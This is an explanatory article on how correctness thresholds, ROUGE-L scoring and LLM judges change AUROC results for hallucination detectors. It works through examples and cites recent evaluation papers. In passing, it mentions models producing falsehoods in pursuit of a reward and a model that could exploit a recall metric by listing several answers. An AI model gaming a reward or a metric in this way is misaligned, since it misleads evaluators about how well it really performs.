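# How the choice of correctness threshold and judge affects the evaluation of hallucination detectors

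## What is measured when a hallucination detector is evaluated?

A large language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. The text is usually fluent even when it is false, and researchers call such fluent falsehoods hallucinations. A hallucination detector gives each generated answer a score meant to be higher when the answer is wrong, so that a user can check or discard answers with high scores. Many detectors estimate the model's uncertainty, based on the idea that when training has not settled the answer to a question, the model's probability is spread over many different answers.

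To evaluate a detector, researchers need answers already labelled right or wrong. Having people read thousands of answers is expensive, so researchers usually label them with an automatic rule, called the correctness function. The published figure for a detector therefore measures how closely its scores agree with that rule's labels. It shows how well the detector finds false answers only to the extent that the rule identifies them correctly.

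### Which hallucinations count

*Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) lists factual fabrication, inconsistency with instructions and failures of reasoning among the forms of hallucination. The evaluations discussed here cover only wrong answers to questions with a known answer. The questions come from public datasets such as TriviaQA (trivia), NQ-Open (real Google searches) and SQuAD (questions on Wikipedia passages). Each dataset supplies a reference answer to every question, often only a word or two long.

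Some detectors target only part of this. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) target what they call confabulations, which are claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, so that a change of random seed can change the answer. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may answer KRAS G12C, which is correct, on one run and KRAS G12D on the next. They distinguish confabulations from consistent errors learnt from bad training data, falsehoods produced in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. But their evaluation counts every incorrect answer, whatever its cause, so a detector of arbitrariness is penalised for missing misconceptions that the model repeats identically every time. They therefore treat their results as a lower bound on how well the method finds confabulations.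 That seems fair, though the method's performance on confabulations alone remains unknown.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a re-evaluation of several detectors, counts refusals such as "I don't have enough information" as hallucinations. The model Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer 924 of the 4,150 SQuAD questions when the prompt included worked examples.

*D-Score* (2026) uses a different task, which is to find texts that contain at least one false or unsupported claim. Whether a claim counts as unsupported depends on what is false or uncertain according to the model's internal knowledge. A long text can fail this test because of a single sentence, so the results are weak evidence of how well a detector works on short answers checked against a reference.

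### One question through the pipeline

The reference answer to the sotorasib question is "KRAS G12C". In the set-up of Farquhar and colleagues, which later work has largely copied, the prompt asks for a single brief sentence. The model generates the answer under test once, at low temperature, a setting that keeps sampling close to the most likely tokens. Suppose this answer is "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12D", which is wrong by one character.

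Next, the detector scores the answer. Some detectors need only this one answer, while others need the model to answer the same question ten more times at a higher temperature. Suppose six of those ten answers name G12D and four name G12C. One simple score is the entropy of that split, −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4), or about 0.67. This score ranges from 0, when all ten answers agree, to ln 10, about 2.3, when all ten differ.

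The correctness function then takes the question, the answer under test and the reference answer, and returns "correct" or "incorrect". *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) sorts these functions into three families. Some count the words that the answer and the reference share, some compare numerical representations (embeddings) of the two texts, and some ask another language model, the judge, whether the answer is right. The first two families produce a number, which the evaluator turns into a label using a cut-off called the correctness threshold. In this example, the wrong answer scores 0.33 on ROUGE-L, a common measure of word overlap, so it is labelled "correct" at a threshold of 0.3 and "incorrect" at 0.5.

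The last step is to repeat this over hundreds or thousands of questions and compare the scores with the labels. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, express this comparison as a correlation between the detector's score and a binary indicator of incorrectness. They consider only rank correlations because the relation is not expected to be linear.

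The score and the label can describe different things. The label applies to the one low-temperature answer, while a score computed from the ten extra samples measures how much the model's answers to the question vary. Those samples can vary even when the low-temperature answer is correct.

### The detectors

Seven detectors recur in the comparisons. Several of them read the network's hidden states, the vectors that it computes internally for each token.

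- Sequence probability is the product of the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens of its answer, and the detector's score is that product with a minus sign. Since the factors are below 1, longer answers tend to look less certain: ten tokens at probability 0.9 give 0.35, twenty give 0.12.

- Perplexity is the exponential of the mean negative log-probability per token. The averaging takes out the direct effect of length, and both answers in the previous example get 1.11.

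- Length-normalised entropy computes the mean negative log-probability per token for each of several sampled answers, then averages over the samples.

- Semantic entropy groups the sampled answers by meaning, putting two answers together if each entails the other, and takes the entropy over the groups. "Paris" and "It's Paris" then do not count as disagreement. The sotorasib calculation above is its simplest version, which uses only the number of answers in each group; the standard version weights them by their probabilities.

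- EigenScore comes from Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*. It represents each sampled answer by a vector from a middle layer of the network, forms the covariance matrix of these vectors and averages the logarithms of its eigenvalues. Answers with similar meanings give eigenvalues mostly near zero; scattered answers give larger ones and a higher score.

- Effective rank (eRank) turns the eigenvalues of the hidden states' covariance matrix into shares of their total and takes the exponential of the entropy of those shares. This roughly counts the directions over which the states spread. *The Illusion of Progress* tried it as a detector on the intuition that hallucination often goes with a collapse into few directions, so that a low value would be the warning.

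- A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, trained to predict from hidden states whether an answer is correct. Its training needs labels too, so a correctness function can enter twice. Santilli and colleagues trained one probe on ROUGE-L labels and another on a judge's labels, and tested both.

### AUROC by hand

The usual statistic is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It has a plain meaning as a probability. Draw one incorrect answer and one correct answer at random:

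AUROC = P(score of the incorrect answer > score of the correct answer)

Ties count as half. Random scores give 0.5, and a detector that puts every incorrect answer above every correct one gets 1. Five invented answers are enough to compute it:

| Answer | Detector score | Similarity to reference | Label at correctness threshold 0.5 | Label at correctness threshold 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | incorrect | incorrect |
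| B | 0.8 | 0.7 | correct | correct |
| C | 0.6 | 0.2 | incorrect | incorrect |
| D | 0.3 | 0.4 | incorrect | correct |
| E | 0.1 | 0.9 | correct | correct |

With the threshold at 0.5, answers A, C and D are incorrect and B and E are correct, which makes six pairs of one incorrect and one correct answer. A scores above both B and E, while C and D both score below B and above E. The detector therefore orders four of the six pairs correctly, and its AUROC is 0.67.

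AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Chen and colleagues define perplexity without the exponential and Santilli and colleagues define it with one, but both versions have the same AUROC on any dataset because the exponential preserves the order.

The name comes from a second way to compute the same number. Anyone who uses a detector has to pick an alarm cut-off, the score above which the system flags an answer. Each cut-off yields two rates, the share of incorrect answers flagged and the share of correct answers flagged by mistake (the false-alarm rate). Suppose the cut-off is lowered past the five answers one by one, keeping the labels from threshold 0.5. Flagging A catches a third of the incorrect answers with no false alarms. Flagging B raises the false-alarm rate to 1/2. Flagging C and D catches the remaining incorrect answers, and flagging E raises the false-alarm rate to 1.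 Plotting the share of incorrect answers flagged against the false-alarm rate gives a curve with height 1/3 over the first half of the horizontal axis and height 1 over the second. The area under the curve is 1/6 + 1/2, which is again 0.67.

### Two different cut-offs

AUROC covers every possible alarm cut-off, so comparing two detectors doesn't require choosing a cut-off. Researchers therefore call it threshold-free, and *The Illusion of Progress*, for instance, describes it as "threshold-independent", but this is true only of the alarm cut-off.

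Computing AUROC still requires labeling each answer as correct or incorrect. When the labels come from a similarity score, they depend on the correctness threshold. This threshold applies to the similarity between the answer and a reference, not to the detector's score. The evaluator chooses it, and users of the finished detector never use it because they have no reference answer to compare with.

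In the table, lowering the correctness threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 turns D into a correct answer. The incorrect answers are now A and C, and the correct ones are B, D and E. The detector ranks A correctly against all three correct answers and C correctly against two, so AUROC rises to 5/6, or 0.83. The model, its answers and the detector's scores have not changed. With only five answers, the effect of one label is exaggerated, but on a real dataset a change of threshold can relabel a large part of the answers.

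Santilli and colleagues use separate notation for the true AUROC, which depends on whether each answer is correct, and the measured AUROC, which depends on what the correctness function returns. A judge that replies only "correct" or "incorrect" removes the numerical threshold, but its verdicts are still the correctness function's output, so its errors affect the measured AUROC. Chen and colleagues also report the Pearson correlation between detector score and raw similarity, which needs no binary labels and therefore no correctness threshold, but errors in the similarity measure still affect it.

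### When few answers are wrong

AUROC does not depend on how common wrong answers are. Suppose that at some cut-off a detector flags 80% of wrong answers and 10% of correct ones. These two rates give the same point on the ROC curve however many answers are wrong, but the share of flags that are justified changes. If 500 answers in 1,000 are wrong, the detector flags 400 wrong answers and 50 correct ones, so 89% of its flags are justified. If only 50 in 1,000 are wrong, it flags 40 wrong answers and 95 correct ones, and the share falls to 30%.

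The precision-recall area is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the alarm cut-off moves. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that the detector flags. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, recommend precision-recall plots when the classes are very unequal in size, because the ROC curve can then make a detector look more reliable than it is. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) qualifies this advice by showing that the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) weights all ranking mistakes equally, while the precision-recall area gives more weight to mistakes among the highest scores. That extra weight suits someone who will check only the few most suspicious answers, but is less clearly right for someone who wants the whole list in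 order.

*The Illusion of Progress* reports both statistics because correct answers may often outnumber hallucinations. In its experiments, they do so only on TriviaQA, where the judge labels 65% to 71% of answers correct. On NQ-Open and SQuAD, the share is 18% to 43%.

The correctness function also affects the precision-recall area that a detector gets by scoring at random. If the detector's task is to find incorrect answers, this area roughly equals the share of answers labelled incorrect. For Mistral 7B's answers to NQ-Open without worked examples in the prompt, *The Illusion of Progress* reports 7.8% correct by ROUGE-L and 39.0% by the judge. Random scores would therefore get an area of about 0.92 with the ROUGE-L labels and 0.61 with the judge's labels, while their AUROC would be 0.5 with either.

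## How does the correctness threshold decide which answers count as wrong?

How strict a correctness threshold of 0.5 is depends on the formula behind the similarity score.

### How ROUGE-L scores an answer

ROUGE-L began as a way to grade automatic summaries and became the most common similarity score in evaluations of hallucination detectors. It relies on the longest common subsequence (LCS) of two texts. This is the longest list of words that occur in both texts in the same order, whether or not other words come in between. Three figures follow from its length:

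- Precision is the length of the LCS divided by the number of words in the answer.
- Recall is the length of the LCS divided by the number of words in the reference.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2PR/(P + R), which simplifies to 2 × LCS/(words in the answer + words in the reference).

Evaluators usually apply the threshold to F1. For example, if the question is "What is the capital of France?" and the reference is "Paris", one of the six words in the answer "The capital of France is Paris" matches. Precision is 1/6, recall is 1, and F1 is 2/7, or about 0.29. The answer counts as correct at a threshold of 0.1 but as wrong at 0.3 and 0.5, while the answer "Paris" alone would score 1.

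The five extra words are harmless to a reader, but each one lowers the precision. When the reference is a single word and an answer of n words contains it, F1 is 2/(n + 1). A threshold of 0.5 therefore rejects every correct answer longer than three words, a threshold of 0.3 rejects those longer than five, and a threshold of 0.1 rejects those longer than nineteen.

Long references allow the opposite error, in which a wrong answer is accepted. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-Based Uncertainty* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) includes a SQuAD question about whom Frick removed from the police force, with the reference "anyone he suspected of being a republican". Suppose a model answered "anyone he suspected of being a Nazi". Six of its seven words match in order, so F1 is 0.86 and the answer passes at every threshold in common use. The correct answer "suspected republicans"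 has only one exact match and scores 0.22. Because the wrong answer scores higher, no threshold can accept the correct answer and reject the wrong one.

Using recall alone would remove the penalty for extra words. Any answer that contains the word "Paris" has a recall of 1, whether it is the full sentence about Paris or "Paris, Lyon or Marseille". Santilli and colleagues warn that a model could exploit recall by listing several answers.

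### Other similarity scores

Several other scores appear in these evaluations, and their values mean different things.

- ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words.
- BLEU, from machine translation, counts shared word sequences, usually up to four words long.
- SQuAD F1 treats both texts as unordered collections of words and computes F1 from the overlap. If a question has several references, it keeps the best score.
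- BERTScore represents each token by a vector, finds the most similar token in the other text, and combines these similarities into precision, recall and F1.
- SentenceBERT similarity turns each whole text into one vector and takes the cosine of the angle between the two.
- AlignScore comes from a model trained to estimate how well one text supports another. Santilli and colleagues group it with the judges, but it returns a number and so still needs a threshold.

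A threshold chosen for one score does not carry over to another. Santilli and colleagues plot 150 answers with BERTScores between roughly 0.74 and 0.90 and ROUGE-L F1 scores between 0 and about 0.6. A threshold of 0.7 would accept all of these answers under BERTScore and none under ROUGE-L.

Santilli and colleagues attribute part of the problem to how word-overlap scores were first used. In question answering, researchers first applied them to systems trained on the dataset being tested, which had learnt to answer in the same form as the references. A general language model that has seen no examples answers in its own style. Putting worked examples in the prompt reduces this difference, but the score still does not distinguish a harmless extra word from a false one.

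### The thresholds in use

Santilli and colleagues found that 0.5 was the most common ROUGE-L F1 threshold in the earlier evaluations they collected. Some researchers test a range of thresholds. In *Semantic Density*, Qiu and Miikkulainen (2024) count an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score exceeds 0.3, then repeat the comparison with thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0.

Word overlap has stayed in use since. Wang and colleagues (October 2025) count an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score is at least 0.5. *Directional Concentration Uncertainty* (2026) requires a score of more than 0.1 on TriviaQA, SQuAD and NQ-Open, so it would accept the full sentence about Paris that Wang and colleagues would reject. Where ROUGE-L was unsuitable, it used a matching procedure based on CLIP, a model that encodes both images and text.

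| Similarity score | Correctness threshold | Source |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.5 | Chen and colleagues |
| ROUGE-L | 0.5 | Wang and colleagues |
| ROUGE-L | 0.3, also 0.1 to 1.0 | Qiu and Miikkulainen |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.1 | *Directional Concentration Uncertainty* |
| ROUGE-1 F1 | 0.1 to 1.0 | earlier work listed by Santilli and colleagues |
| SQuAD F1 | 0.3 | Farquhar and colleagues |
| SentenceBERT | 0.9 | Chen and colleagues |
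| AlignScore | 0.5 | earlier work listed by Santilli and colleagues |

Even the choice between "at least" and "more than" can matter, because short texts produce only a few possible scores. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the question was which genes affect a patient's response to the drug warfarin. The reference is a list of twelve items, the model answered "VKORC1 and CYP2C9", and the evaluation counted this as correct. If the score is the best match with any single item on the list, it is 2 × 1/(3 + 1), or exactly 0.5, so a threshold of "more than 0.5" would have counted the answer as wrong.

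Wang and colleagues defend their choice of ROUGE-L, arguing that it is reliable when the reference answers are short and the dataset contains many correct answers. Their reason is that it checks whether the key words of the reference appear in the output. They consider embedding similarity more error-prone because a small addition to an answer can make it look different in meaning from the reference. They recommend other methods for long texts and multi-turn conversations.

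The comparison with keyword marking fits recall better than F1, because F1 also penalises extra words around the keyword. The difference may be small on the paper's data, since the models in its examples mostly answer in a few words. "Yuri Gagarin" against the reference "Gagarin" scores 0.67 and passes. The same answer as a sentence, "The first man sent into space was Yuri Gagarin", would score 0.2 and fail. The paper's defence relies on reading individual cases, and it gives no measured rate of agreement with human labels.

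Other researchers don't use word overlap to label answers. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) uses AlignScore instead, which it describes as fairer and more sensitive to context than purely lexical scores. It also tunes a parameter of some of its detectors to maximize AUROC on the benchmarks. Because AUROC depends on the correctness labels, the labels affect both how those detectors are tuned and how they are evaluated.

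### Agreement with human labels

One way to choose between thresholds is to compare the labels they produce with human labels. Santilli and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answer 450 questions, 150 each from TriviaQA, NQ-Open and SimpleQA (a set of short factual questions), and collected four human annotations for each answer. They asked the annotators to judge whether the answer meant the same as the reference and to ignore their own knowledge, so any mistakes in the references carry over to the human labels.

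The measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

Suppose an annotator calls 60 of 100 answers incorrect, an automatic rule calls 50 incorrect, and the two agree on 80. Labels assigned at random in those proportions would agree on half of the answers (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5). Kappa is then (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.6. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

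The table gives the range of kappa over the four sets of human labels.

| Score and threshold | All 450 answers | TriviaQA | SimpleQA | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L F1, 0.1 | 0.45–0.47 | 0.41–0.47 | 0.10–0.13 | 0.48–0.55 |
| ROUGE-L F1, 0.3 | 0.20–0.21 | 0.07–0.09 | 0.38–0.48 | 0.26–0.29 |
| ROUGE-L F1, 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |
| SentenceBERT, 0.4 | 0.47–0.50 | 0.34–0.42 | 0.04–0.13 | 0.47–0.53 |
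| SentenceBERT, 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L recall, 1.0 | 0.71–0.75 | 0.50–0.61 | 0.65–0.79 | 0.67–0.77 |
| AlignScore, 0.5 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.71–0.79 | 0.59–0.90 | 0.77–0.88 |

Across all 450 answers, ROUGE-L F1 agrees moderately with people at a threshold of 0.1, weakly at 0.3 and no better than chance at 0.5, the most common setting in the literature. SentenceBERT at a threshold of 0.9, another published setting, also has an agreement score of 0, which is chance level. Two people agree with each other at 0.83 to 0.86 on the same scale, and the prompted judge's agreement with people comes close to that.

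The prompt explains much of the failure at 0.5. Santilli and colleagues asked for "a single brief but complete sentence", and a complete sentence that contains a one-word reference answer almost never reaches an F1 of 0.5. A threshold that may be adequate for short phrases can therefore fail completely when the prompt changes, so copying a threshold from an earlier paper is safe only if the answers have a similar form. The models in Wang and colleagues' study mostly answered in short phrases, so this result does not show that the study's labels are worthless.

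The best threshold also varies between datasets under the same prompt. On TriviaQA, ROUGE-L F1 has an average kappa of about 0.43 at a threshold of 0.1 and 0.08 at 0.3. On SimpleQA, the average kappa is about 0.11 at 0.1 and 0.42 at 0.3. An evaluator who tuned the threshold on either dataset and applied it to the other would lose most of the agreement.

Differences in reference length could produce this pattern. The sentence about Yuri Gagarin scores 0.2 against its one-word reference, so the threshold must be 0.2 or lower to accept it. If the reference is the date "12 March 1987", the wrong answer "The bridge was opened to traffic in June 1987" shares only the year and scores 0.17, while the same sentence with the correct date scores 0.46. A threshold of 0.1 accepts the wrong date, and a threshold of 0.3 rejects the correct answer about Gagarin. Santilli and colleagues suggest the task and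 the wordiness of the answers as explanations, but they don't isolate the effect of reference length.

Some scores are less sensitive to the threshold. ROUGE-L recall can only be 0 or 1 when the reference is a single word, so every threshold in between gives the same label. AlignScore also maintains high agreement over a wide range of thresholds. BERTScore, by contrast, reached a kappa of only 0.13 to 0.16 on the full set, even at 0.8, the threshold Santilli and colleagues chose because it agreed best with the annotators.

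These figures come from one model and one prompt, with only 150 answers per dataset. The human labels are also less reliable on SimpleQA, where agreement between two people ranges from 0.60 to 0.85. The gap between 0.11 and 0.42 is too large for that to explain, but small differences in the SimpleQA column are weak evidence.

### When nearly every answer gets the same label

Kappa can be 0 even when two sets of labels agree on most answers. If an annotator calls 60 of 100 answers incorrect and a rule calls all 100 incorrect, they agree on 60%. But the agreement expected by chance is also 60%, so kappa is 0. Santilli and colleagues describe this as a degenerate outcome of poor thresholding, in which almost all answers receive the same label.

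AUROC also becomes unstable when a strict threshold leaves few correct answers, because it is computed from pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. If only five of 450 answers are correct, each of the five appears in a fifth of the pairs, so moving one from the bottom of a detector's ranking to the top can change AUROC by 0.2. If no answers are correct, there are no pairs and AUROC is undefined.

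Evaluations of long answers can run into the same problem. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba et al., 2026) compares 46 uncertainty estimators, partly on long answers. It uses a language model to split each long answer into single claims and check these against Wikipedia passages. The score, F1@32, combines the share of claims the passages support with the number of supported claims relative to a quota of 32. An answer counts as an error if it scores below 0.5. When every claim is supported, an answer needs 11 claims to reach 0.5 and 27 to reach 0.9. If a model never wrote an answer with 27 supported claims, a threshold of 0.9 would label all its answers as errors, and AUROC would be undefined.

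BLEU and ROUGE-2 can fail less visibly than a score that returns an undefined value. Ielanskyi and colleagues found this when they investigated why these two scores disagreed with the other word-overlap scores. ROUGE-2 looks for matching sequences of two words and BLEU for sequences of up to four, and the widely used implementation returns zero whenever the answer or the reference is shorter than two words for ROUGE-2 or four for BLEU. Most references in the question-answering datasets they examined have only one or two words. If the answer and the reference are both "Paris", for example, both scores are zero, and the answer counts as wrong at any positive threshold.

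Under BLEU, an answer can count as correct only if the reference has at least four words, regardless of whether the model knew the answer. Ielanskyi and colleagues add that BLEU values tend to be low anyway, so the usual threshold of 0.5 suits it poorly. BLEU and ROUGE-2 also agree misleadingly often, partly because both return zero for the same short texts. Short references explain much of the agreement among other ROUGE variants too. With a one-word reference, ROUGE-1 always equals ROUGE-L, so getting the same result from both adds no evidence.

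### How a threshold reverses the order of two detectors

A moderate change of threshold can leave plenty of answers in both classes and still change which detector wins. Consider six invented answers with similarity scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0.35, 0.2 and 0, numbered 1 to 6 in that order. Two detectors rank them from least to most suspect:

- Detector A: 3, 4, 1, 2, 5, 6
- Detector B: 1, 2, 5, 6, 3, 4

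At a threshold of 0.3, answers 1 to 4 are correct and answers 5 and 6 are incorrect, which gives eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Detector A ranks both incorrect answers as more suspect than all four correct ones, so its AUROC is 1. Detector B ranks answers 5 and 6 as more suspect than answers 1 and 2 but less suspect than answers 3 and 4, so it orders four of the eight pairs correctly and its AUROC is 0.5.

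At a threshold of 0.5, answers 3 and 4 become incorrect and only 1 and 2 remain correct. Detector B now has all four incorrect answers above both correct ones and reaches 1. Detector A treats 3 and 4 as the least suspect of all, gets only the pairs with 5 and 6 right, and drops to 0.5. The same calculation at other thresholds gives:

| Correctness threshold | Answers labelled correct | AUROC of A | AUROC of B |
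|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.38 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 1, 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

Both detectors rank answers 1 and 2 as less suspect than 5 and 6. They differ only on answers 3 and 4, which are the ones the threshold relabels. A is the better detector if 3 and 4 are correct answers in full sentences, and B is better if they are wrong answers that share some words with the reference. Their similarity scores are compatible with either case, so someone would have to read the two answers to find out.

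Published comparisons show milder versions of this effect. *Uncertainty in Language Models* (2024) varies the threshold for several combinations of model, dataset and similarity score, including GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama-2-7b-chat on TriviaQA. It finds inconsistent assessments with both the area under the precision-recall curve and the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, which tracks how accurate the remaining answers are as the system discards the most uncertain ones. It attributes the inconsistency to ad hoc thresholds.

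Qiu and Miikkulainen found that their method, semantic density, outperformed the others at every ROUGE-L threshold they tried from 0.1 to 1.0. Its AUROC generally rose with the threshold, while that of most other methods fell. They suggest that better correctness checking might increase the advantage further, since a higher threshold is a stricter check. That inference is doubtful, because a stricter ROUGE-L threshold is not necessarily more accurate. In the human comparison by Santilli and colleagues, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.5 removed all agreement with the annotators. Semantic density's lead at every threshold tested is better evidence for the method than the widening gap.

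Replacing ROUGE-L with a judge also changes which answers are labeled wrong. For answers from Mistral, *The Illusion of Progress* reports a correlation of only 0.55 between the detectors' AUROCs under ROUGE-L's labels and their AUROCs under the judge's labels.

The risk that a different threshold will change which detector ranks first is greatest when detectors are nearly tied. Wang and colleagues propose a detector based on the effective rank of hidden states from several sampled answers. They treat a high rank as a sign of hallucination because it means that the answers diverge. Their detector has the highest AUROC in 8 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, but its average lead over the best rival across datasets is only about 0.002 for Llama-2-7b, 0.003 for Llama-2-13b and 0.002 for Mistral-7b, all with labels from a ROUGE-L threshold of 0.5. A different threshold could remove leads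 this small by relabeling only a few answers.

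## Why do different judges label the same answer differently?

The label a judge gives an answer can change with the judge's model, prompt and sampling temperature, the reference answer, and the rules for counting refusals and partly correct answers. The evaluator has to choose all of these, even though a judge needs no correctness threshold.

### From prompt to label

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) distinguishes language-model judges that pick the better of two answers from those that grade one answer at a time. Evaluations of hallucination detectors use the second kind. According to the paper, grades of single answers are likely to shift more than preferences between two answers when the judge model changes.

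Ielanskyi and colleagues use a template that gives the judge the question, the reference answer and the answer under test, and instructs it to respond only with yes or no. The judge usually replies in two or three tokens. A program then labels the answer correct if the reply contains "yes", and incorrect otherwise. Even this step can cause errors, because if the judge replied "Correct", the program would label the answer incorrect.

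### The model and the temperature

Ielanskyi and colleagues compared sixteen judge configurations. They used Llama 3 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, two sizes of Qwen2.5, and DeepSeek-v3, with two prompts and temperatures of 0.5 and 1. Judges of similar size tended to agree with each other. On tasks where a program could check the answers, larger judges agreed more closely with the program.

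Temperature had a relatively minor effect, perhaps because it matters mainly for borderline answers, and most short factual answers are probably not borderline. Suppose that at temperature 1 a judge gives "yes" (correct) a probability of 0.6 and "no" a probability of 0.4. It will label the same answer incorrect in about four runs out of ten. A temperature of T raises the odds to the power 1/T, so at 0.5 the odds of "yes" rise from 1.5 to 2.25, and the judge still says "no" in about three runs out of ten. If "yes" starts at 0.99 instead, "no" comes up about once in 100 runs at temperature 1 and once in 10,000 at 0.5, so the label rarely changes at either temperature.

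Newer judges still differ from one another. *AMA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of memory in AI agents, used Qwen3-32B as its judge and checked it on 300 answers from GPT-5.2, where it matched the human labels 92.67% of the time. With the same prompt, it agreed with GPT-5.4 on 92.8% of answers and with GPT-5.2 on 91.8%, so changing the judge would relabel about one answer in thirteen. *AMA-Bench* treats this agreement as evidence that its rankings of methods do not depend on the judge. The figures don't establish that, because two methods with similar scores could swap ranks if far fewer answers were relabeled.

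Ielanskyi and colleagues left out reasoning judges, which write out intermediate steps before giving a verdict, because they cost much more and their verdicts are harder to extract. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026), a study of vision-language models, provides some evidence on such judges. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each graded the same 250 responses, with a Krippendorff's alpha (agreement among raters, corrected for chance) of 0.867. The judges scored on a scale, and the sample covered the whole scale evenly, which tends to make agreement look high. The result may not carry over to yes-or-no labels for short answers.

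### What the prompt asks

Ielanskyi and colleagues use two prompts that differ by only a few words. In the equivalence prompt, taken from Farquhar and colleagues, they give the judge an "expected answer" and ask whether the proposed answer means the same. In the correctness prompt, they present the reference as one of several "example answers" and ask whether the proposed answer is correct.

The judge's prompt can change the label, as a question from *The Illusion of Progress* shows. The question is "What is one element a topographic map shows?", the reference answer is "Relief", and the model answered "Elevation". A judge with the equivalence prompt could reasonably reject this answer, because elevation is the height of a point and relief is the variation in height across an area. A judge with the correctness prompt should accept it, because topographic maps do show elevation.

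The correctness prompt accepts more valid answers but relies more on the judge's own knowledge. If the reference is only an example, the judge has to decide whether a different answer is true, and it may share the tested model's misconceptions. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists knowledge bias among the known systematic errors of judges, along with sensitivity to the prompt and positional bias. Positional bias mainly affects judges that compare two answers.

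*The Illusion of Progress* gives its judge, GPT-4o-mini, four worked examples but no definition of correctness. The judge continues the pattern with "correct", "incorrect" or "refuse". In one example, the reference is "Quinn Sullivan, Eric Gales" and the wrong answer is "Ronnie Earl", which doesn't settle whether an answer with just one of the two names would count as correct.

Adding worked examples to a judge's prompt may matter less than changing the question. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a benchmark of riddles from many cultures, adding ten examples changed the judges' kappa with human labels by about 0.01 or less.

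### When valid answers need not resemble the reference

The prompt had its largest effect on COLLIE, a dataset of constrained writing tasks. Suppose the task is to write a sentence of exactly eight words that ends in "river". The reference might be "The old mill stood beside the quiet river", and a model might write "Every summer my cousins swim in that river". Both sentences satisfy the constraint, but they mean different things. A program can check the constraint by counting the words and comparing the last one to "river". Exact correctness is a label from a deterministic check like this, which uses no threshold or judge.

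Ielanskyi and colleagues used COLLIE's checking program to test the judges. They compared the detector ranking from the program's exact labels with the ranking from each judge's labels. Only the largest judges with the correctness prompt produced a ranking that correlated with the program's. Judges with the equivalence prompt failed because a valid answer can have a completely different meaning from the reference.

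Rewording the prompt was not enough for the smaller judges because they also had to check whether the answer met the constraint, which takes more implicit computation than comparing two short texts. Trivia answers are much easier to judge, so a judge that fails on COLLIE won't necessarily fail on TriviaQA. But a judge tested on trivia needs a new test before anyone uses it on a task with many valid answers.

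### Refusals

A refusal makes no false claim, but it doesn't answer the question. A yes-or-no judge will normally label it incorrect because it doesn't mean the same as the reference answer. *The Illusion of Progress* puts refusals in a separate category but still counts them as hallucinations.

Whether refusals are counted as wrong or left out affects many labels. When the prompt included worked examples, Llama 3.1 8B refused 692 of the 3,610 NQ-Open questions, about five times as many as without examples. The judge labelled 29.2% of all the model's answers correct, and leaving out the refusals would raise this share to about 36%. Refusals make up 27% of the answers that count as wrong, so a detector's result depends partly on the scores it gives them. Mistral 7B refused only two TriviaQA questions when the prompt had no examples, so the choice hardly matters there.

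How a judge labels refusals can have a large effect on AUROC. Suppose that of 100 answers, 40 are correct, 40 are wrong and 20 are refusals, and that a detector reaches an AUROC of 0.8 on the correct and wrong answers alone. If the model refuses those 20 questions the same way in every sample, a detector based on disagreement gives the refusals its lowest scores. Counting them as wrong then lowers AUROC to (40 × 0.8 + 20 × 0)/60, or 0.53. If refusals still count as wrong but the detector gives them its highest scores, AUROC rises to 0.87.

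Whether to count refusals depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to find false statements should leave them out, because the user can already see that the model didn't answer, but should count them if the goal is to find every question the model failed to answer.

### Partly correct answers

Judges who give binary labels must also decide whether an incomplete or vague answer counts as correct. The annotation guidelines of Santilli and colleagues allow extra detail that doesn't contradict the reference, but they reject an answer that lacks essential information and leave annotators to decide what is essential.

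*Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a study of how different sources of uncertainty affect detectors, uses separate judge prompts for questions with one answer, questions with several answers and ambiguous questions. For questions with several answers, a list passes if every item in it is correct. If the question is which countries border Switzerland, "France and Italy" would pass and "France and Spain" would fail. Under the equivalence prompt, "France and Italy" would probably fail, because it does not mean the same as the full list of five countries.

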